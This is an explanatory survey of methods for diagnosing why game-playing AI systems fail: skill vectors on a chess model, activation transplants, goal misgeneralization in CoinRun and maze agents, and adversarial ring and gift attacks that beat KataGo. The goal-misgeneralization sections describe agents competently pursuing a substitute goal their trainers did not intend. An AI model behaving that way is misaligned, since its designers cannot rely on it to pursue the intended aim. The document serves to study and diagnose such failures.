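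Some changes to a network, such as adding the same vector to its activity at every move, add no information about the position. If play recovers, the network must already have encoded the facts it needed. Other changes supply one particular fact, such as which pieces are pinned. If play then recovers, the network was probably missing that fact, because repeating something it already encoded and used shouldn't help much. This second inference is a little weaker, because a network might encode a pin too faintly for its later layers to pick up, and a stronger copy would help in that case too. It is therefore best to run both kinds of experiment.

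How much a result is worth depends on how likely it was under each fault:

odds after = odds before × P(result | weak play) / P(result | breakdown).

Suppose, for illustration, that the two faults seem equally likely, and that a change would restore play 80% of the time if the fault is weak play but 10% of the time if it is a broken representation. If play recovers, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of weak play. If the chances were 95% and 90% instead, the odds would barely move from even. Long retraining on the failed positions would be similarly uninformative, since it would probably repair either fault.

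Recovery is rarely complete, so it helps to report the share of the loss that a change recovers:

r = (w_changed − w_strange) / (w_familiar − w_strange),

where w_familiar and w_strange are the player's scores on familiar and strange positions, and w_changed is its score on the strange positions after the change.

### Adding skill to a chess model

Karvonen built a skill vector to test whether his chess model was imitating beginners after random openings. He ran the model on 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, averaged its activations between turns 25 and 35 in each group, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. He then added a small multiple of this vector to several of the model's later layers, at every character of the game record. Subtracting the vector instead should make the model play worse.

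The vector is the same in every position, so it contains no information about where the pieces stand in the current game. If the random opening had destroyed the model's internal representation of the board, the vector could not have restored it.

The model played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's lowest level, with draws counted as half a win. The margin of error is at most about 1.4 percentage points.

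| Model and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The 16-layer model lost 52.9 points with the random opening, and the skill vector restored 26.5 of them, so r is 50%. The 8-layer model lost 33.9 points, and the skill vector restored 15.6, so r is 46%.

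Karvonen also trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It classified 90.5% of ordinary games correctly, and it labelled 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Subtracting the vector cut the larger model's win rate from the normal start to 11.9%, below its win rate after random openings, while over 98% of its moves stayed legal (last column of the table). Lowering the level of play that the model imitates can evidently reduce its win rate that much without destroying its knowledge of the rules.

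Part of the fall after random openings therefore came from imitating weak players. That explanation can't apply to the chess network of Mészáros and colleagues, which learned only from moves that Stockfish rated best and so had no weak players to imitate.

### What the skill vector leaves open

The vector also helped from the normal start, by 2.7 percentage points for the larger model and 5.2 for the smaller one, so it might simply make the model stronger everywhere. Subtracting those gains before computing r lowers the shares to 45% and 31%. But percentage points are a poor unit here, because a gain near 70% isn't equivalent to the same gain near 17%. By the Elo formula, the vector was worth about 23 points to the larger model from the normal start and 232 after a random opening. For the smaller model, the figures are 36 and 155. A general boost in strength should have been worth roughly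 the same in both settings. Karvonen attributes the small gain on ordinary boards to the training data, where the average player was rated 1690, already better than the model, so there was little weakness to remove.

A more serious worry is that a random opening may shift the model's activity by a constant amount unrelated to skill. Later layers might then misread a correctly encoded board, and the skill vector might happen to partly reverse the shift. The same shift could push nearly every game to one side of the skill probe, which would make the 99.4% weaker evidence than it looks. In that case the experiment would still count against a complete breakdown, because the model would still encode the board correctly, but imitation would be the wrong explanation.

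Two experiments could test whether the model plays badly after a random opening because it is imitating weak players, and neither requires editing its internal activity. In the first, Stockfish would play both sides well for twenty moves after the random opening, and the model would then take over. If the model was imitating weak players, its play should improve, because the recent moves would look like those of strong players. The second would repeat the random-opening test on a different model, which Karvonen trained on games where a full-strength Stockfish played White and described in his first post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024). That model has almost no weak play to copy as White, so if imitation is the explanation, a random opening should hurt its play as White much less.

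The size of the effect also depends on how one builds the vector. When Karvonen took the direction from the weights of the skill probe instead of averages, the larger model won 42.2% of its games after random openings, nearly as many as before, but the smaller one won only 24.7%, which cuts its recovered share from 46% to 27%. He chose the layers and strengths that worked best, so all these figures are probably slightly high.

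Half the loss remains unexplained. In his follow-up post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the model struggles with unfamiliar games or has more ability that a better edit would bring out. His Stockfish control showed that lopsided openings don't account for much of the loss. Some of it could come from the model losing track of the board. Most of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested made an illegal move in nearly every game against at least one opponent, perhaps because unusual play makes such networks lose track of the board.

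Neither Karvonen's paper nor his two posts report the board probe's accuracy after the same random openings. With that probe, a tester could divide the model's moves by whether the probe read the whole board correctly. If the remaining blunders were as common on correctly read boards as on misread ones, the unexplained half would probably be weak play too. If they clustered on the misread boards, and a refitted probe misread the same boards, some of that half would come from a broken representation.

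### More search, or the missing fact

Letting the player search more is the easiest experiment but one of the least decisive. Search works out consequences from the exact rules, so it can compensate both for a network that encodes a position wrongly and for one that encodes it correctly but chooses badly. More search made KataGo much harder to fool with Lan and colleagues' meaningless stones, but we can't tell which of these faults it compensated for.

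A large search is more informative when it fails. The program has evaluated thousands of later positions and still chooses the wrong move, so its value network probably makes the same mistake in most of them. The tester can follow the losing line by hand and note where the network's value becomes correct. In the pinned-knight example, the value might stay wrong until White has taken the pawn and the knight has failed to recapture. The network would then have been wrong for as long as the correct value depended on the pin, as expected if it didn't represent the pin at all. This still isn't proof, because the network could have represented the pin but given it too little weight. The Go programs that lose to encircling attacks are the best-documented case of search failing to correct a misjudgement.

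Supplying the missing fact in the input is closer to a real test. For a player that reads a list of moves, the tester can add the current board. For a general language model, the tester can add a line to the prompt. *ChessArena* did something similar by listing the legal moves, although this tells the model which moves are legal. A better addition would be a fact that bears on the right move without naming that move, such as "the black knight on f6 is pinned".

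AlphaZero's input has no place for a sentence like that, so the tester would have to add a grid marking the pinned pieces and train a new network that uses it, alongside a control network whose extra grid contains something useless. If the first network handles the strange positions and the second doesn't, the original network probably failed because it missed the pins. Adding an input can also rule out a cause, as the extra history did for Kong and colleagues' Chomp player.

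As a control, the tester can give the network a false fact, such as marking a free knight as pinned. If the network starts to treat the knight as pinned, it is using the new input. If its moves don't change, it may be ignoring the input, so a failure to recover in the strange positions is weak evidence about whether its representation is broken.

### Transplanting activity from a familiar position

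A tester can also supply the fact inside the network. The tester finds a familiar position where the relevant fact is the same and the network plays well, records the network's activity there, and copies the part that encodes the fact into the network while it processes the strange position. If play recovers, the later layers can use the fact when they get it, so the network's original activity in the strange position must have failed to provide it in usable form. If play doesn't change, the fault probably lies elsewhere.

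The clearest study of transplanting in a game used mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent often went to the corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 region in that corner. They found that 11 of the 128 grids of activity about halfway through the network marked the cheese's location, even in places where it had never been during training.

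They then replaced those 11 grids with the same grids from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at a junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second case is the control for the effect of transplanting things other than the cheese's location. The 29-point difference is decent evidence that the agent uses these grids to find the cheese.

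Mini and colleagues also set just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a large positive value. This often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

If an agent encodes the cheese but still walks to the corner, its representation hasn't broken down, or at least not in the obvious way. Mini and colleagues picked out the 11 grids by eye. Directly comparing the grids in mazes where the agent ignored the cheese with those in mazes where it didn't would strengthen the evidence.

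Finding a matching position is the hard part in chess. If the strange position contains a third white knight, the tester might replace that knight with a bishop and use an engine to check that the pin and the best move are unchanged. Copying all the activity would be uninformative, because the network would then play the familiar position. The tester should copy only the activity for the squares involved in the pin, or only the component along a probe's direction for pins, and repeat the transplant from a matching position without the pin as a control.

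The choice of layer can decide the result. Karvonen erased pieces from the internal board of his 8-layer model by editing one layer at a time. Without an edit, 41.0% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 7.7% after edits at layer 1, 85.5% at layer 5 and 42.5% at layer 8. A transplant at the last layer could therefore fail even if the network had relied on the fact two layers earlier. Before trying strange positions, the tester should transplant the fact between two familiar ones and confirm that the move changes as expected.

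### Retraining a little

If the network still represents the relevant facts about a position but uses them badly, a little retraining should fix its play. In the strictest version of this test, the tester freezes every weight outside the output layer, fits a new output layer to correct moves in half of the strange positions, and tests it on the other half. The frozen layers compute what they did before, so any improvement on the held-out half must come from information that was already in the last hidden layer.

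This method comes from image recognition, where researchers use it on classifiers that have learned to rely on the background of a photograph. Published uses of it to diagnose game-playing AI are hard to find, so its reliability in chess or Go is unknown.

A few hundred positions are too few to retrain a network's move output if the last hidden layer has 1,024 numbers and there are 1,968 possible moves, because about two million weights connect them. Retraining the value output is more practical because it has only about a thousand weights. The last hidden layer may also have discarded a fact that earlier layers encoded. If retraining the output layer fails, the tester can unfreeze the last two layers, then the last three, and note when the score on held-out positions recovers. Each extra layer makes a recovery weaker evidence that the original network encoded the fact, because the new weights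 could be computing it.

Brief fine-tuning goes further by changing all the weights. The choice of test matters more than the number of training steps. If the network trains on positions with three knights and also improves on positions with three rooks, it probably needed only a small correction to something it already computed. If it improves only on near copies of the training positions, it is probably learning them one by one. Zahavy and colleagues saw both patterns in their chess puzzles, where learning transferred well between similar puzzles but poorly from one fortress to a different one.

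The closest thing to a brief fine-tuning test in a game comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for 200 million steps on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin randomly, the agent collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. Another agent first played 50 of the changed levels without reward. The researchers' software then produced two guesses at the reward, a person could pick the right one, and the agent trained for 100,000 more steps using that guess. It collected the coin in 71.70% of levels it had not trained on.

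Those extra steps were only 0.05% of the original training, so the agent didn't have to relearn the game. But such quick retraining doesn't show that the agent had already encoded the coin's location, since it could have kept its ability to run and jump and learned about the coin from the new training. The method is also proprietary, and the evidence for it comes from the company that developed it.

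### Competent play towards the wrong aim

The 59.13% is weak evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing, because a program that ignores the coin does almost as well. Armstrong and colleagues tested a program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, and it ran into the coin 55.50% of the time. If we treat that as the chance rate, the trained agent scores 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

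Langosco and colleagues, who first ran this experiment, call the failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays capable in the new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing in training could teach the agent to prefer the coin. This differs from what testers usually think of as weak play, because the agent still avoids the monsters and reaches its destination.

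Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d),

where η is the probability given to each goal or rule beforehand. The agent has misgeneralized if its reward is low and the first number is larger on average. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. Paths that went straight to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. In any large game the calculation is intractable, as they acknowledge.

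In practice, scoring the player on both the true goal and the substitute goal is enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in their own maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. On levels where the two goals conflict, their agents scored low on the true goal and high on the substitute. A merely incompetent agent would have scored low on both.

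The tester has to guess the substitute goal first, and the guess can be wrong. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just going right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Its value network, however, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different wrong goals, and a tester who inferred the agent's goal from the value network would have got it wrong.

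The value network's output was about the same with and without a coin on the screen, across 950 images. A network that never needed to locate the coin separately from the end of the level may not have learned to encode it. In that case, the agent has the wrong aim partly because its internal representation leaves out the coin. A probe for the coin's location would help to settle this. In the maze, the activity that Mini and colleagues found suggests that the agent did encode the cheese.

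An agent can keep a wrong goal of this sort even when surprisingly many training levels contradict it. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in two of the three games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, agents kept the wrong goal until it differed from the right one in about 10% of training levels. In the third game, 1% was enough.

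Rare exceptions may not help, because they barely lower the average score of an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the intended and wrong goals conflict in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this. They also show that, in theory, training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score removes the problem. In their experiments, this helped in most cases but not all.

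An agent can also pursue the wrong goal consistently enough for its choices to be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects of a given colour and shape, some on one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of mostly unfamiliar objects. They gave each object a score, similar to an Elo rating, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced the agents after the second. An agent with a broken internal representation would be unlikely to show such consistent preferences.

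Which goal an agent learns is harder to predict from first principles. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

Like the CoinRun agent, a model that imitates weak players competently pursues something its user doesn't want. But Karvonen's model was still doing what its training rewarded, which was predicting the next move, while the CoinRun agent earned less of its own reward. The corresponding test in Horde, where White has no king, would give Black a choice between winning pawns and aiming its pieces at the square where a castled king usually stands.

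### A decision table

The table gives the expected result if only one fault is present. "Strange positions" are positions where the player fails. The legal-move row applies only if nothing filters out illegal moves.

| Observation in the strange positions | Weak play | Representation breakdown | Imitated weakness | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-move rate | Stays high | Often falls, unless legality doesn't depend on the lost fact | Stays high | Stays high |
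| Refitted probe for the needed fact | Reads it | Fails at every layer | Reads it | Usually reads it |
| Adding a skill vector | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain, and much less on familiar positions | Little gain |
| Supplying the fact, as input or by transplant | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Retraining only the output layer | Large gain on held-out positions | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain, if the new labels reflect the right goal |
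| Brief fine-tuning | Fast, and carries over to new variants | Slow, or limited to near copies | Fast | Fast, once the examples separate the two goals |
| More search | Usually helps | Helps only if the search gets past the misjudged positions | Usually helps | Little help, since the search pursues the same wrong goal |
| Score on a suspected other goal | Low | Low | Low, but the moves resemble those of weak players | High |

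No single row is decisive, and a high legal-move rate is particularly weak evidence. Faults can also occur together. The gains from different experiments then needn't add up to 100%, because two changes may each fix the same blunder.

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A chess network reads the full board, plays without search and learned from human games of all levels. Its designers removed every position in which one side had three knights from the training data. They test the network on 1,000 positions where White has three knights and the best move depends on a pin. For comparison, they copy each position with a bishop in place of the third knight, and keep only the pairs where an engine confirms that the pin and the best move are unchanged.

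| Test | Familiar positions | Three-knight positions |
|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 90% | 50% |
| Legal moves | 99.9% | 97% |
| Best move found, with skill vector | 91% | 54% |
| Pin probe, original weights | 97% | 64% |
| Pin probe, refitted on 500 positions | 94% | 66% |
| Best move found, after transplanting the pin | 90% | 78% |
| Best move found, after transplanting from a board without the pin | 61% | 49% |
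| Best move found, with retrained value output | 90% | 55% |

The network loses 40 points on the three-knight positions. Adding the skill vector recovers four of those points, so r, the share of the loss recovered, is 10%. Subtracting the vector's one-point gain on familiar positions lowers r to 7.5%. With 1,000 positions in each sample, a four-point difference could be chance unless the designers test the same positions with and without the vector. Either way, imitating weak players accounts for at most a small part of the loss.

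Always answering "no pin" would be right 60% of the time on these boards, because the designers also ran the probe on versions with the pin removed. The refitted probe, at 66%, barely improves on that. The 94% accuracy on familiar positions shows that 500 examples are enough to fit a good probe. The retrained value output does little better. Both results suggest that the network no longer encodes the pin, at least in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

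Transplanting the pin from the matching familiar board recovers 28 of the 40 points, or 70%. Transplanting from a board without the pin recovers nothing, and it makes play worse on familiar positions, where the network already had the pin right. The later layers can evidently use a pin when they get one. The designers conclude that most of the loss comes from representation breakdown, and they look next at the 22% of positions that the transplant didn't fix. In half of those, the network trades queens instead of taking a free pawn. They measure how often it trades and find that it does so whenever it is a piece ahead, which is sound in human games but wrong in these positions.

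## A full diagnosis: Go programs and encircling groups of stones

KataGo loses ring-shaped groups of stones to opponents that amateurs can beat. This is the best-documented real failure of a learned game player, but researchers have run fewer tests on it than the designers in the invented case, who could run every test they wanted. Published transplants and refitted probes for these positions are hard to find, though the existing evidence still covers several rows of the decision table.

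### Liberties, capture and rings

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19, and the stones don't move afterwards. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent can't play in a one-point eye unless the move captures stones, because the new stone would have no liberties. The opponent can never capture a group with two eyes, because they would have to fill both and can't fill either one first. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group often decides the game.

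In these diagrams X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point.

```
Closed ring              Open chain

O O O O . O O O O        O O O O . O O O O
O X X X X X X X O        O O X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O        O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O        O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O        O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O        O X X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O O        O O O O . O O O O
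```

Suppose White's outer stones are safe and White holds the points just beyond the diagrams. On the left, Black's 20 stones form a cyclic group, a connected chain that closes into a large ring. White's inner group has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. The ring has no eyes and only two liberties, at the top and the bottom. White can capture it by filling them one after the other, and Black can't prevent this.

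The only difference on the right is that a white stone replaces the black one at the ring's top left corner. The two black stones beside it are no longer connected along the board's lines, so the chain is open. White's inner group is still cut off from the outer stones, and Black's position is just as lost as before.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the attack research, describes how such positions arise. The adversary builds a group where KataGo will surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them.

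### What the attack achieved

Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. The adversary itself used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that this KataGo network is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

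The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never played either program before and planned its moves as if both were KataGo. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5% of games is about 580 points weaker than the opponent. ELF OpenGo had won all its games against top professionals, so an ordinary player would have to be very strong by human standards to win that often against it. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a weakness that ELF shares with KataGo.

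People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one memorised sequence of moves.

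An earlier adversary from the same project used a different method. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computer programs use, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Once KataGo had a hard-coded rule against passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. The ring attack works with or without that rule.

### General weakness, copied weakness and wrong goals

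KataGo is a strong player in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that even without search it plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. A collapse during training would have damaged this ordinary play too. KataGo also can't have been imitating weak humans, because it learned from games against itself.

A wrong goal is also an unlikely explanation. The ring games use the same rules and scoring that KataGo trained on, so they don't separate the intended goal from a substitute the way moving the coin did in CoinRun. (A wrong goal is a more plausible explanation for the passing trick, which depends on how the game is scored.) The remaining explanations are a search that is too shallow, a poor choice of move from a correct internal picture, or an internal picture that is wrong about the ring.

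### Does more search cure it?

If KataGo lost only because it didn't look far enough ahead, more visits should make the problem disappear. Raising the visits about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million, reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. The 72% comes from 50 games and has a 95% interval of 58% to 83%, so the drop from 82% at one million visits could be chance. The many parallel threads that KataGo needed at ten million visits may also have weakened it a little.

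The website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five games that KataGo lost while searching a million visits per move. It also gives positions where KataGo didn't find the correct move even with a billion visits. The researchers picked these positions because KataGo failed in them, so they don't show how often it fails. But they show that in some ring positions, even a search far too large to be practical isn't enough.

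We should expect this if the value network misjudges the ring itself, because averaging can't remove an error that nearly every evaluation shares. Only lines that reach the capture give a correct result, and KataGo's search is unlikely to explore them while its policy and value networks both treat the ring as safe.

### What KataGo predicted while it was losing

For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then reversed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

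Wang and colleagues measured the size of these errors as −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave the actual result. The error is 0.69 if KataGo gave the actual winner a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave the winner a 1% chance. In the games that the adversary won, the average error stayed well above the average in KataGo's self-play games until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

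Here the value estimate itself was wrong, and it became right at about the time the capture was obviously imminent. If the program had evaluated the position correctly but chosen its move badly, the value estimate would have reflected the danger and the program would still have played elsewhere. The Nim position showed this kind of failure, since the value network correctly rated a losing move that the policy preferred.

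Some programs have an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. Unlike a win probability, this output can show which stones the network misjudged, because predicting who will own a group's points is close to predicting whether the group will survive. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) added this output to two networks of their own in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. One network used only convolutions, the usual layers in Go programs, which combine information from each point and its immediate neighbours. The other also had three transformer blocks, which let every point draw on every other point at once. They tested both on 24 ring games from the attack on KataGo.

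The output ranges from −1 (White's point) to +1 (Black's), so the squared error is 4 for a confident wrong answer and 1 for an output of 0. The squared error averaged 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. If both had always been fully confident, they would have been wrong about 65% and 27% of the time. These rates are close to the 70% and 24% of games that the original adversary won against the two networks when play resumed from these games. In the example Ju and colleagues print, the convolutional network assigned the ring to the side that was about to lose it.

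Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so a program can acquire this blind spot without self-play. But they were much weaker than KataGo, so some of their losses may have had other causes.

### Wu's double-counting hypothesis

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed a specific cause. In a convolutional network, information about a liberty at one end of a long group has to travel step by step to the other end, so Wu suggests that the network learns to pass running totals along the group. In an early version of this explanation, posted in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he compared the procedure to walking along a group in every direction and counting until the group ends, which never happens if the group forms a ring.

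Let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. Each stone i sends its neighbour j the message

m(i→j) = ℓ(i) + Σ m(k→i),

where the sum runs over i's other neighbours in the group. Each stone then estimates the group's liberties as ℓ(i) plus all the messages it receives.

In the open chain above, the messages stop at the two ends, and every stone gets the correct total of two. In the closed ring, the messages have gone all the way round after 20 steps, and every stone receives a total of two from each side, so its count is at least four liberties. After 40 steps the count is at least eight. White needs two moves to capture the ring, but the network's total would suggest that the group has plenty of time. A correct method has to keep track of which stones it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity.

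The simple method works on any group that branches without closing, and Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Training would therefore put almost no pressure on the network to learn the harder method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape.

The example is a simplification, because KataGo's input already includes information about liberties. Wu expects strong networks to track something closer to the number of moves the opponent would need for a capture, which can differ from the number of liberties. The same fault could affect how the network counts eyes. If it counted a ring's only eye twice, it would treat the ring as permanently safe.

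Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. When he opened a ring but left the inner group surrounded, as in the right-hand diagram, the misjudgement went away. It didn't seem to matter whether the liberties lay inside or outside. This is good evidence that the closed shape triggers the error, although he has described examples and not published counts. It is weaker evidence for double counting, since any method that fails on closed shapes would also stop failing when the ring was opened. Before anyone had tested a different kind of network, Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at above 70%.

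### What probes and interventions have tested

In the most detailed study of KataGo's internals, Wang and colleagues also compared a ring with an almost identical position, in which they had changed a single stone to break the ring. They recorded the network's activity on both boards. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (grids of activity with one number per board point) differed strongly. A later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions differed from the old one in the same channels.

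The network evidently responds to the closed ring. Double counting would produce a difference like this, because the totals would grow on the ring and stay correct on the open chain, but an unrelated ring detector that later layers misuse would produce one too. The obvious next step is to copy those channels from the open position into the closed one and see whether the value estimate drops. Wang and colleagues present the channels as a lead for further work and don't claim to have found the mechanism.

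In 2023, Haoxing Du carried out an intervention of this kind on Leela Zero for a different long-range pattern, the ladder. In a ladder, an attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, repeatedly putting it one move from capture. The group escapes if it runs into a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker. Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a breaker. On average, the network gave the attacker's next ladder move a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

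Du then copied activity from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one, and measured how much of the difference in log-probability each copy reproduced. Copying one channel out of 256 in the first five layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference, while the next most influential channel reproduced 15.7%. A convolutional network can carry information across much of the board, and a tester can find where it does so.

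Du didn't test rings, but two of the findings are relevant because they suggest that a network can use a set of special cases where a person would use one rule. Leela Zero seems to use separate channels for ladders that run in different directions, which a human player sees as the same pattern. It also judged ladders much less accurately when they started out shorter or longer than the ones in the test, perhaps because such lengths were rare in training.

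Ju and colleagues probed their own networks for ladders. They froze each network, trained a new output to predict whether the chased group would escape, and tested it on 166,500 positions. The predictions were right 59% of the time on the convolutional network and 80% on the mixed network. Half the groups escaped, so guessing would be right about half the time, but the test counted uncertain answers as errors, so 59% is somewhat better than it looks. The result shows that long-range facts are hard for convolutional networks even in familiar positions from human games. A similar probe for the safety of rings, refitted at every layer, would be more useful for this diagnosis.

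### Training on rings

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack in progress, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, the May 2023 version of KataGo, playing without any search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

It didn't work against adversaries that had trained further. The table gives the results of ring attacks on the defended networks. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, the 27% from *Beyond the Board* (a summary by the research group FAR.AI), and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

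| Defended network | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be read as a trend, because each adversary had a different amount of training. The 17.5% is also based on only 40 games. In each case, though, an attacker could adapt. Wu added positions from the adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network, and an attacker using a larger, more oblong ring then beat the May 2024 network in more than half of games.

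Tseng and colleagues also ran a longer contest of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained a KataGo network against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved network. The KataGo network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won over 95% of games against that adversary with 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100% even against such a weak player.

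The final network beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but it lost 42% of its games at 65,536 visits to the final adversary. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as training the network. Another adversary started from an early version that didn't yet use rings, and it still learned a ring attack, although it hadn't trained against any of the intermediate networks. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made the network harder to beat when it searched but hadn't removed the weakness.

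### The gift attack

One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained exploited a weakness unrelated to rings of stones. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network running at 512 visits, though about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, in a shape where KataGo would normally capture one stone in return. Here the recapture would repeat an earlier position, so superko forbids it, and an adversary group that was effectively captured survives. KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but the network has to predict the problem a few moves before the mark appears.

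Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different superko rule, even though the network receives the rule as input and the rule decides the game. This test is a version of the false-fact control. He suspects that the shape is usually harmless in ordinary games and that the network has generalised too far from them.

The gift attack, unlike the ring attacks, is much less effective against a large search. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so the search can look past it to positions that the network evaluates correctly. This difference supports the explanation that search helps so little against ring attacks because the misjudged group may stay on the board for dozens of moves.

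### Are convolutions to blame?

If Wu is right that the network passes totals from neighbour to neighbour, one with long-range connections might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer trained only on self-play games. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top human professionals, and won two of three games against professionals.

At 65,536 visits, the Go program lost 78% of its games to an adversary that had trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks. It misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, so the size of a ring can't fully explain the errors.

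Convolution is therefore not the sole cause, but it may still contribute. The transformer was weaker than KataGo and had far less training, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. The mixed network of Ju and colleagues lost to the ring adversary about a third as often as their convolutional one, but they tested it only against the original adversary. KataGo also became nearly immune to that adversary and then lost to a newly trained one, so the mixed network may be vulnerable to a new adversary too.

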